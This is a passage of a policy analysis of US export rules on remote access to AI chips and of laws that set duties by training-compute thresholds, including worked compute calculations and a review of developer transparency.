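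Two steps in 2026 came closer to the November rule. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set new conditions for licences to export certain chips to China. One condition, in the Federal Register text, required the final recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. This already made chip owners responsible for knowing who their remote users were, but only if they bought under those licences. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports that in May BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's overseas subsidiaries still needed licensed chips wherever they operated. Neither step settled whether a Chinese company could rent chips in somebody else's data centre in Malaysia.

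The November rule settles that and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS kept the provision that extends US export law to many advanced chips made abroad, including chips already built into foreign servers. Without that provision, the new rule would not cover much of the equipment in foreign data centres.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The licence requirement applies when a data centre provides, or is expected to provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

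TPP, short for total processing performance, is the measure of a chip's computing power in US export law. It multiplies the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, that is

989 × 16 = 15,824

Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in question, so the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

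To be exact, 758 chips fall just short of 12 million and the 759th goes over. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a similar estimate from TechCrunch of about 750. The hardware formula shows what 758 chips could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation:

758 × 7,776,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That would be enough to train a dense model with 70 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens. It is about one forty-third of the 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example, which a customer with 758 chips would need more than ten years to reach. Any restricted company that rents a cluster large enough for a frontier run will therefore exceed the BIS threshold many times over.

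One advantage of TPP over FLOP as a legal measure is that nobody has to find out which number format the customer used. An H100's TPP is roughly the same for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, because the higher speed at 8 bits offsets the smaller number of bits. But TPP measures only how fast a cluster can compute, so a TPP threshold doesn't cap the total computation. A restricted company could rent 700 H100s for a full year without reaching the threshold and perform about 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times as much as the 758 chips would in 90 days.

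### Linked data centres and separate customers

The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", so a data-centre operator can't stay under the threshold merely by spreading its chips over several buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that these are sites whose physical or digital connections let them work together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two sites, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP and the two together provide 12.7 million, so the chips need a licence if the sites are linked.

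The definition depends on how the operator runs its network, so two sites can meet it even if the customer did not train one model across both. Large cloud companies routinely move work and copy data between locations, so many of their sites would probably meet it. Two sites belonging to unconnected operators probably would not, which leaves customers some room to avoid the rule by splitting work between them.

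The rule is less clear about several customers at one site. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from the same data centre. Each has access to 4.7 million TPP, and together they have 14.2 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find it unclear whether the rule requires adding them together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as what the data centre provides to "a" restricted company, whereas most other law firms write "companies". Counting each customer separately would be better for finding large training runs, since unrelated companies are presumably not training one model. But the rule's stated purpose is closer to limiting how much American computing power China can use overall, and adding the customers up would suit that better.

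Operators also have to decide how to count the chips a customer rents. This is easy for a reserved cluster, because the contract gives the number. If a customer rents by the hour, the number may change during the day, and the operator has to choose between the peak, an average, and the most the customer could have used. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to document the method they choose. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing they rent to restricted companies separate from the rest. A separate cluster would also be much easier for an inspector to count.

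### The customer's customer

A Chinese company could try to avoid the rule by paying a company in Singapore to rent the chips and train a model on its behalf. The introduction to the rule covers this case. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier also needs a licence if it has reason to know that the data centre's customer is training models for a restricted company, taking part in such training, or providing models to such a company. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI.

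The last of these categories is so broad that, read literally, it could include a European developer that rents a cluster in Malaysia, trains a model for general sale, and has one Chinese company among thousands of clients. BIS may not intend to go that far, but a cautious data centre operator would have to ask its customers about their own clients. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that existing contracts may give the operator no right to an answer.

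No measurement could replace those questions, because power readings look the same whoever the model is for.

The law firms also differ on which companies count as restricted. Most mention only the location of a company's headquarters or ultimate parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes any company that people or entities in a restricted country own or control. Holland & Knight also thinks the rule's note on customer checks covers control as well as ownership. The difference could matter for a company headquartered in Singapore with a controlling shareholder in Shanghai.

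### When a data centre won't answer

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which, as in the 2024 draft, includes awareness of a high probability of that use. Because this test alone would reward suppliers for not asking questions, the November rule requires them to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether any customers have owners or controllers in the restricted countries. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping or be presumed to have known about the restricted use.

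The requirement that a data centre explain to its supplier how it checks its customers before it can buy more chips is probably the most effective part of the rule. The supplier wants the sale, so it has a reason to press for an answer, whereas a regulator in Washington could hardly question every data centre in Southeast Asia. But the supplier is a poor judge of the answer, because it profits from the sale and has no access to the data centre's accounts. A data centre that gives a detailed but false description of its customers may well get its chips.

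Suppliers don't have to track the chips indefinitely. If a sale needs no licence, the supplier must warn the buyer that a later change to a restricted use would require one. After that, whoever has the chips is responsible for complying. BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer even if the chips don't move, so an operator that bought 5,000 H100s for local customers would need a licence before renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese company.

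The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. The exemption requires a filing with BIS and applies only if the restricted company uses the computing exclusively for this purpose. Exclusive use would be hard to check from outside. Recommender systems also need training, so a classifier that detects training would not show whether the customer was training a recommender or a language model.

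### The 90-day transition and earlier rentals

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and a pending application is not enough. Data centres that continue serving those companies without a licence after that date may "face future export restrictions".

This duty applies to data centres that provide a "significant volume of compute power". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the rule doesn't expressly define the phrase. Jones Day take it to mean the same 12 million TPP as the main threshold, and The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) also equates the two. That is the most natural reading, but BIS could later adopt a lower figure, so an operator that provides 10 million TPP to a Chinese customer takes a risk by relying on it.

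The operator has a second reason to worry. BIS now maintains that the 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China has always covered some rentals. Holland & Knight quote its test, which covers a remote user that takes more than half of a data centre's total computing capacity. The old restriction and the new one therefore catch different arrangements:

| Data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Over half the capacity? | Over 12 million TPP? |
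|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 (9.5 million TPP) | Yes | No |
| 20,000 H100s | 1,000 (15.8 million TPP) | No | Yes |

The first data centre may have needed a licence since 2023 under BIS's interpretation, even though it stays below the new threshold. BIS advises companies that broke the older restriction to report themselves.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along without anyone noticing. Their criticism is persuasive, because the earlier text did not mention remote access and BIS's own advice suggested there was no ban. BIS may still learn a lot if companies come forward, including which Chinese customers rented how many chips, but companies that doubt the legal theory have less reason to do so.

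### The monthly reports

The rule separately requires a licence for almost any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because the US government thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips from these countries. Holland & Knight's summary also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but most other summaries list only the five.

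Shipments to companies with an American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need this licence, but the supplier must report them to BIS every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the contents of a report:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, product name and model number
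- the TPP and the quantity
- the date of the transaction.

BIS would learn more from such a report about an American company's chips in Malaysia than it knows about the company's chips in Virginia. It could use the number of chips and their TPP to calculate the most computation they could perform in a given time, but it would not know how long any job ran or how efficiently the job used the chips.

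It might not know who rented the chips either. The report has to name additional end users, and BIS elsewhere describes companies that rent capacity as "remote" end users, so a large tenant might have to be named. But a supplier can name only the tenants it knows about at the time of shipment, so a developer that rents the cluster a year later would not appear.

### What BIS learns about training runs

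Most of the information that the rule produces stays with companies unless something prompts them to send it to BIS.

| Information | Who has it first | When BIS receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre's description of its customer checks | The chip supplier | If BIS asks for the supplier's records |
| Restricted customers and their owners | The data centre | With a licence application or a self-disclosure, or if BIS investigates |
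| Chips shipped to American companies in the five countries | The chip supplier | Every month |
| Claims that a customer runs only recommender systems | The party relying on the exemption | When that party files for the exemption |

BIS should therefore get a much better idea of which Chinese companies rent large clusters abroad and who owns them, but it won't get a list of their training runs. None of the reporting duties covers the number of operations in a run, its start date or the resulting model, all of which the 2024 draft would have covered in some form. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so it could require these details as a condition of a licence.

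The rule also reveals almost nothing about American developers, because they are not restricted companies and can train in the United States with chips that were never exported. If they trained in one of the five countries with monthly reports, the reports might reflect it, but only as a shipment of chips to the company that owns the site.

The rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it also seems to exclude a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. Commerce's 2024 draft would have covered that customer through the American cloud provider. That draft appears to have stalled, so BIS could know more about a cluster that a Chinese company uses in Malaysia than about one it uses in Texas.

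### Legal authority and enforcement

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the power to regulate remote access. BIS had earlier advised that computing services fell outside the export rules. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority from Congress. BIS can answer that the November rule regulates goods, because the licence attaches to a chip and export law has long restricted what buyers do with controlled goods. That answer is fairly strong for new shipments but weaker for chips that a foreign company has already installed and now rents to someone else, because only the service changes.

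Even if the rule is lawful, BIS may struggle to enforce it. It has to find the staff to process applications from existing data centres in 90 days, and then to detect operators that never apply. Most of those operators are in other countries, and BIS cannot easily inspect their records. WilmerHale also see signs of disagreement within the government about issuing the rule, pointing to BIS's unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

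BIS's main leverage is the supply of future chips. It can refuse further shipments to an operator or put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign companies. That is a serious threat to a cloud company that expects to replace its chips every few years, but a much weaker one to a shell company created to run a single cluster. BIS also intends to pressure governments. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

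Host governments could give BIS the independent evidence it lacks. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If Malaysia shared those figures, BIS could compare them with suppliers' records and look for sites that used far more power than their declared chips need.

BIS may still revise the rule, which it issued as an "interim final" rule that took effect before the public could comment. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing data centres need their licences. Jones Day, writing on 1 December 2026, describe no amendments, but BIS warns on its website that the reporting instructions may change. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method of adding up capacity to be among the main subjects of comment.

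## Reporting duties triggered by training compute

The November export rule concerns companies from China and a few other countries, so it hardly affects the largest American developers. Laws with a training-compute threshold do apply to them, because these laws place the reporting duty on whoever trains the model, even if that company owns its data centre.

The European Union requires developers to notify it of very large models and to record the training compute. California and New York use compute only to decide which companies must publish safety documents and report accidents. A developer in California has to estimate its training compute to find out whether the state's law applies, but it doesn't have to disclose the estimate.

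### The main regimes compared

| | US order of 2023, with BIS's 2024 draft | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revoked in January 2025 | In force | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Pending in Congress |
| Threshold | 10^26 FLOP, or a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue for the main duties | 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties for companies with high revenue and AI spending |
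| Who reports | Developers and cluster owners | Developers | Developers | Developers | Developers |
| What | Training plans, security and test results, or the cluster's size and location | Notice of the model, with evidence, and compute in the technical documentation | Safety framework, model report and incidents | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership | Model report and incidents, plus a framework, audit and registration for larger companies |
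| To whom | BIS | European Commission | The public and the state's emergency office | The public and the state's financial regulator | The public and the Commerce Department |
| When | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it | At release, and within 15 days for most incidents | Within 72 hours for incidents | At release, and within 72 hours for incidents |
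| Published? | No | A list of models, without their compute | Yes, with redactions, except incident reports | Yes, with redactions, except incident reports | Yes, with redactions, except incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 or a year in prison | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |

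Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as a new frontier safety bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a guide to the FRONTIER Act, groups SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as "closely related" statutes. The federal clause aimed at all three covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. This suggests that SB 315 resembles California's law, but the clause isn't detailed enough to rule out a duty to disclose training compute.

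Utah's HB 286 would also have set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but it died in the state senate after the White House objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The revoked federal scheme

President Biden's 2023 executive order came closest to giving the US government advance notice of American training runs. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. A company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the government about the training, its protections against theft of the model, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP.

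The order also applied to anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster, even if they trained nothing on it. The owner had to report the cluster's location and total computing power if the machines sat in one data centre, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. In H100s working with 16-bit numbers, that is

10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips

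A cluster of that size could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days at 40% utilisation. The 32,500 chips in the earlier example fall far short of that size, so a developer using them would have had to report the run but not the cluster. But the duty to report clusters was easier to check, because an inspector could count the machines without knowing how efficiently they worked or what they were doing.

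In September 2024 BIS proposed turning the order into a quarterly reporting requirement. A company would notify BIS if it was carrying out a covered run or acquiring a covered cluster, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The Defense Production Act would have kept the answers confidential. BIS could therefore have learned of a 90-day run before it began and asked follow-up questions during it, which none of the state laws allows.

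President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule. His own order of 2 June 2026 relies on cooperation. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, but that the order rules out compulsory licensing. This access is to finished models, whereas the 2023 order also covered planned ones.

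### Europe's two-week notice

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission and include evidence that the model meets the test, which in practice means a compute estimate. The Commission expects developers to make that estimate before starting a large pre-training run, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

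In the earlier example, the 32,500 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP on day 9. A developer that waited until then would still have to notify the Commission by day 23, with 67 days of training left. It could argue in the notice that the model is not dangerous despite its size, but the Commission would know about the run either way.

Providers must also include the training compute in the model's technical documentation, along with the number of parameters, the training time, the energy used and a description of the data. The Commission's AI Office can demand this documentation. Providers of most smaller general-purpose models must prepare it too, so the office can obtain compute figures for many models that never require a notice.

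The law covers models that developers place on the European market. If an American company trains a model only for its own use and never offers it in Europe, the Commission may not learn about it. That is a serious limit if developers keep their most capable models in-house for long periods.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules or give misleading answers. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that can afford a frontier training run.

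### What the state laws leave out

SB 53 requires the developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish a report when it releases the model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. If the developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. New York's amended law has similar requirements but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

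Neither state requires the developer to report the training compute, the number of chips or the start date. When a developer publishes a report because SB 53 requires it, readers can infer only that the developer believes the model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. They can't tell from it whether the true figure was just above the threshold or 20 times higher, and the report may appear months after training ended.

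There is a reasonable case for designing the laws this way, since a state office with few technical staff can probably do more with a risk assessment than with a count of operations. But the developer has already calculated the count, so reporting it confidentially would take almost no extra work, and it would let the state see which models were close to the threshold and how quickly runs were growing.

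### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would create a federal version of the state laws under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A company's duties would increase with the combined size of the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

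| Developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | None beyond compute | Report on each new model at release, and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish a safety framework, pay for an annual audit, register, and report the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
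| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

The model report must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended use and restrictions, along with any catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Registration requires the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Neither the report nor the registration has to include training compute, and the bill does not require the developer to announce a training run in advance.

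A large developer may not "develop" a frontier model without registering, but registration need not give advance notice of individual training runs. The company files once a year, with updates when its details change, and doesn't have to list its runs. A company that first qualifies as large when it starts a frontier run gets 90 days to register. With the cluster in the earlier example, it could finish the run before the deadline.

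The revenue test leaves a larger gap. A well-funded laboratory could spend $5 billion on training and still avoid the duties of a large developer if it sold almost nothing. If it kept the model in-house, it would not have to produce a model report either, because only released models require one. The government might then hear of the model only if something went wrong. A test that covered companies with either high revenue or high spending would close this gap.

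The bill allows the Under Secretary to raise the compute threshold but not to lower it. Its drafters may have wanted to spare smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. But algorithms are also improving, so a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today may take much less in a few years. The Under Secretary would then have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

The July text would also have stopped states from filling these gaps. It barred them from imposing new duties on developers to disclose a model's "characteristics, capabilities, training, or deployment" in connection with catastrophic risk. The ban would almost certainly have covered a state law requiring developers to declare their compute for that purpose, even though the federal government would not have collected the figure itself.

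### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that its sponsors split into 11 bills, as Saxena explained in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could get a floor vote in December.

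After Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, Trahan began rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. It would also override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, so a state could require declared compute after all.

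Trahan published a summary of the revision on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the current Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before it ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and Trahan would have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain even with Democratic majorities, because a Republican president would have to sign it.

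### Stricter federal proposals

Several other proposals would give the government more information before release. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models and information about their training. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The Commerce Department would write the regulations for covered models and could use them to require developers to report how much compute they used for training. By the time of the review, however, the developer would have finished most or all of the training.

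Two more proposals soon followed. In November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and later a discussion draft (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

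Requiring approval before release is a much heavier burden than requiring notice before training, but the government doesn't necessarily learn of a run any sooner. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something closer to advance notice. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his proposals include mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models. If developers had to file those assessments with an agency, the agency would learn of each run before it began.

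### What counts towards the total

The European Commission's guidelines detail which work a developer must count toward training compute, while SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act each cover this in one sentence, with nearly identical wording.

| Work | European Commission | SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
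| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Training the large model behind a distilled one | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Modification by another company | Can make that company responsible above one third of the original compute | Unclear |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer uses a score for each attempt to adjust the model's parameters. Producing the attempts is the same computation as inference, and it can take more computing than adjusting the parameters. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act name reinforcement learning without separating these steps, so the natural reading is that both count. A developer who counted only the adjustments could report a much smaller total.

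It is less clear whether compute used to produce synthetic data counts under the American texts. Under both, the total "includes" the original run and later modifications. That wording means other work could count too, but a developer could argue that producing data comes before training and isn't part of it. The argument is weaker if the developer produced the data solely for the model being trained.

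Distillation can reduce the total far more. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters, itself trained with 10^26 FLOP, writes 5 trillion tokens of training text. Using only the forward pass, that takes

2 × (400 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

A smaller model with 30 billion parameters then trains on 20 trillion tokens, including that text:

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

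Even under the European rules, the developer would count only 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the smaller model, less than the 10^25 threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

The FRONTIER Act takes a model's ancestry into account in one situation. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would normally extend to later models trained substantially on its outputs. Developers could likewise report which large model a distilled one was trained from, which would be more informative than adding the two models' training compute together.

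### When another company modifies a model

European guidelines generally make a company responsible for a general-purpose model it modifies if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that limit is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, and the original model posed systemic risk, the limit is a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In this example, the limit could therefore be ten times lower if the original developer kept its training compute secret.

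The American wording is less clear about whether a developer that fine-tunes a model must count the compute used to train the original. Suppose a university takes an openly available model that another developer trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and spends 10^22 FLOP on fine-tuning it. At 40% utilisation, that is about 7,000 H100-hours, or $21,000 at the $3 hourly price assumed earlier. The university's own work is far below the threshold, but if it must also count the original run, its model is above the threshold and it owes a model report when it releases the model.

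The second reading is more sensible, because a $21,000 project shouldn't bring the same duties as a frontier training run. But under it, a company could add 9 × 10^25 FLOP of its own training to somebody else's model and still count as below the threshold, though the result would have taken 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in all. Europe's one-third rule handles both cases better.

### One model, two totals

The treatment of synthetic data can determine whether a model crosses the 10^26 FLOP threshold. For example, a developer might train a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens. An older model of the same size generates 15 trillion tokens of private training text, and the developer includes 5 trillion of them in the 34 trillion. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning take another 10^25 FLOP.

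| Work | Calculation | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (34 × 10^12) | 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Assumed | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Total without synthetic data | | 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Writing the synthetic data | 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Total with synthetic data | | 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP |

Under a narrow reading of SB 53, the developer has no frontier model and does not have to file a report. If SB 53 counted training compute the European way, the same model would be about 4% over the threshold.

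The dispute wouldn't matter for this model in Europe, where either total is about ten times the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would matter for a model made with a tenth of the compute, whose total would be either 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, or 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above it.

The European Commission allows a 30% margin, which is larger than the gap between the two totals. A more exact counting rule would settle which duties a developer has, but developers could therefore still report different figures for identical models. A regulator concerned about such cases could require developers to notify it from, say, half the threshold upwards and decide for itself which models needed attention.

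### Checking a declared figure

An authority can start with arithmetic. Suppose a developer declares 6 × 10^24 FLOP, comfortably below the European threshold, for a dense model with 120 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The first formula gives

6 × (120 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The declaration is wrong by far more than 30%, and the developer would have to explain the discrepancy. This check needs only documentation that European law already requires, not access to the model or the data centre. It catches mistakes and careless lies, but a careful liar would also change the number of tokens to 8.3 trillion so that the figures agreed.

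Chip-hours are a better test because another company may have recorded them. At 40% utilisation, the true run would take about 7.6 million H100-hours. If the developer rented the chips, the invoice would list at least that many hours, and the declared 6 × 10^24 FLOP would imply a utilisation of only 22%. The developer might reply that its software was inefficient or that nearly half the hours went to failed experiments.

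An inspector could test the first excuse by running the developer's training program on the same cluster for an hour and measuring the speed. If utilisation was 40%, inefficiency could not explain the gap. Testing the second excuse would require the job logs, which show when each experiment ran and on how many chips. Developers routinely save intermediate copies of the model during training, and the inspector could rerun the stretch between two copies to check whether the logs describe real work.

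These checks are much easier if the developer cooperates. The European Commission can demand information from the developer and fine it for misleading answers, so it could ask for invoices and logs. It has less direct power over an American cloud provider that rented out the chips. If the developer has its own data centre, an inspector would have only the developer's logs, perhaps supported by records of chip purchases and electricity bills.

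In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would give outside auditors access to a large developer's records, staff and systems. Very large developers would also have to open their unredacted records to a licensed assessor, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. Auditors could use their access to examine training logs, but their task is to judge whether the company manages risk properly, so they might never recalculate the training compute. Adding that calculation to their duties would be a small change.

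Auditors may start work before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, which handles AI policy, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The auditors could get access to the relevant records, but this instruction alone wouldn't require them to check compute or tell the government the result.

A dishonest developer has the most to gain by claiming to be just below the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that says it trained its model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would not have to hire an auditor or register, so nobody would routinely examine the records that could prove it wrong. The bill's access powers apply only to companies that have already crossed the threshold. European law is stronger on this point because it also requires most developers of smaller general-purpose models to document their compute.

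An American authority would therefore need a lead from outside the company. Published estimates are usually too imprecise to provide one. A cloud provider's billing records might, but no federal law in force requires providers to report American customers. Employees could also provide one, since they may know which training jobs went into the released model. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation if they report violations, mainly those whose work concerns safety risks. The engineers who schedule the training jobs may not qualify.

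## What the public can learn about training compute

Journalists and independent researchers have to work from what a developer publishes and what they can find out about its data centres, because they can't demand job logs or invoices as a regulator might. The developers of the largest models publish almost nothing about compute, so most available figures are outside estimates.

### What developers publish

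The most thorough survey is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It graded 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each had made public, mostly about its flagship model as of May 2025. Nine questions cover compute: the number of operations in the final training run, the total including experiments, the length of the run, the number and type of chips, who supplied the computing, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the company divides its chips among its teams.

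Seven companies filled in their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores. The average score on compute was 26%.

| Company and model | Compute questions satisfied, out of nine |
|---|---|
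| IBM (Granite 3.3), Writer (Palmyra X5) | 9 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 4 |
| AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6), Meta (Llama 4) | 2 |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3), Amazon (Nova Premier), Google (Gemini 2.5), xAI (Grok 3) | 1 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4), Midjourney (V7), Mistral (Medium 3), OpenAI (o3) | 0 |

Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for the final run, and their models are small. IBM put the cost of the final pre-training run of one Granite model at $2 million. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier and 40% utilisation, that would buy about 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of California's threshold. Writer's compute budget of about $6 million would buy 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Wan and colleagues note that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute.

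A company can get a high score without publishing every figure. A developer that rents its chips may not know how much energy they used, so the researchers gave a point to companies that said so and named the supplier that did know. They generally also gave the point if a company explained that a contract prevented disclosure.

A developer can also score low and still publish enough for outsiders to estimate its training compute. Alibaba satisfied only one of the compute questions, but it published the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which is enough for the 6 × P × D formula. Meta and DeepSeek published both figures too. DeepSeek also disclosed its chips and the length of its run, so an outsider can check that estimate against one based on hardware. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI published neither figure.

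OpenAI and Anthropic even failed the question about who supplied the computing. Their partnerships with cloud companies are well known, so they presumably lost the point for not saying whose chips trained these particular models.

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score on all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of that fall is artificial, because the researchers replaced 55 of the questions and made others stricter. But the share of contacted companies that submitted a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, and some companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs published a training compute figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its 2024 model but none for its 2025 model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google published its documentation for Gemini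 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took up the issue.

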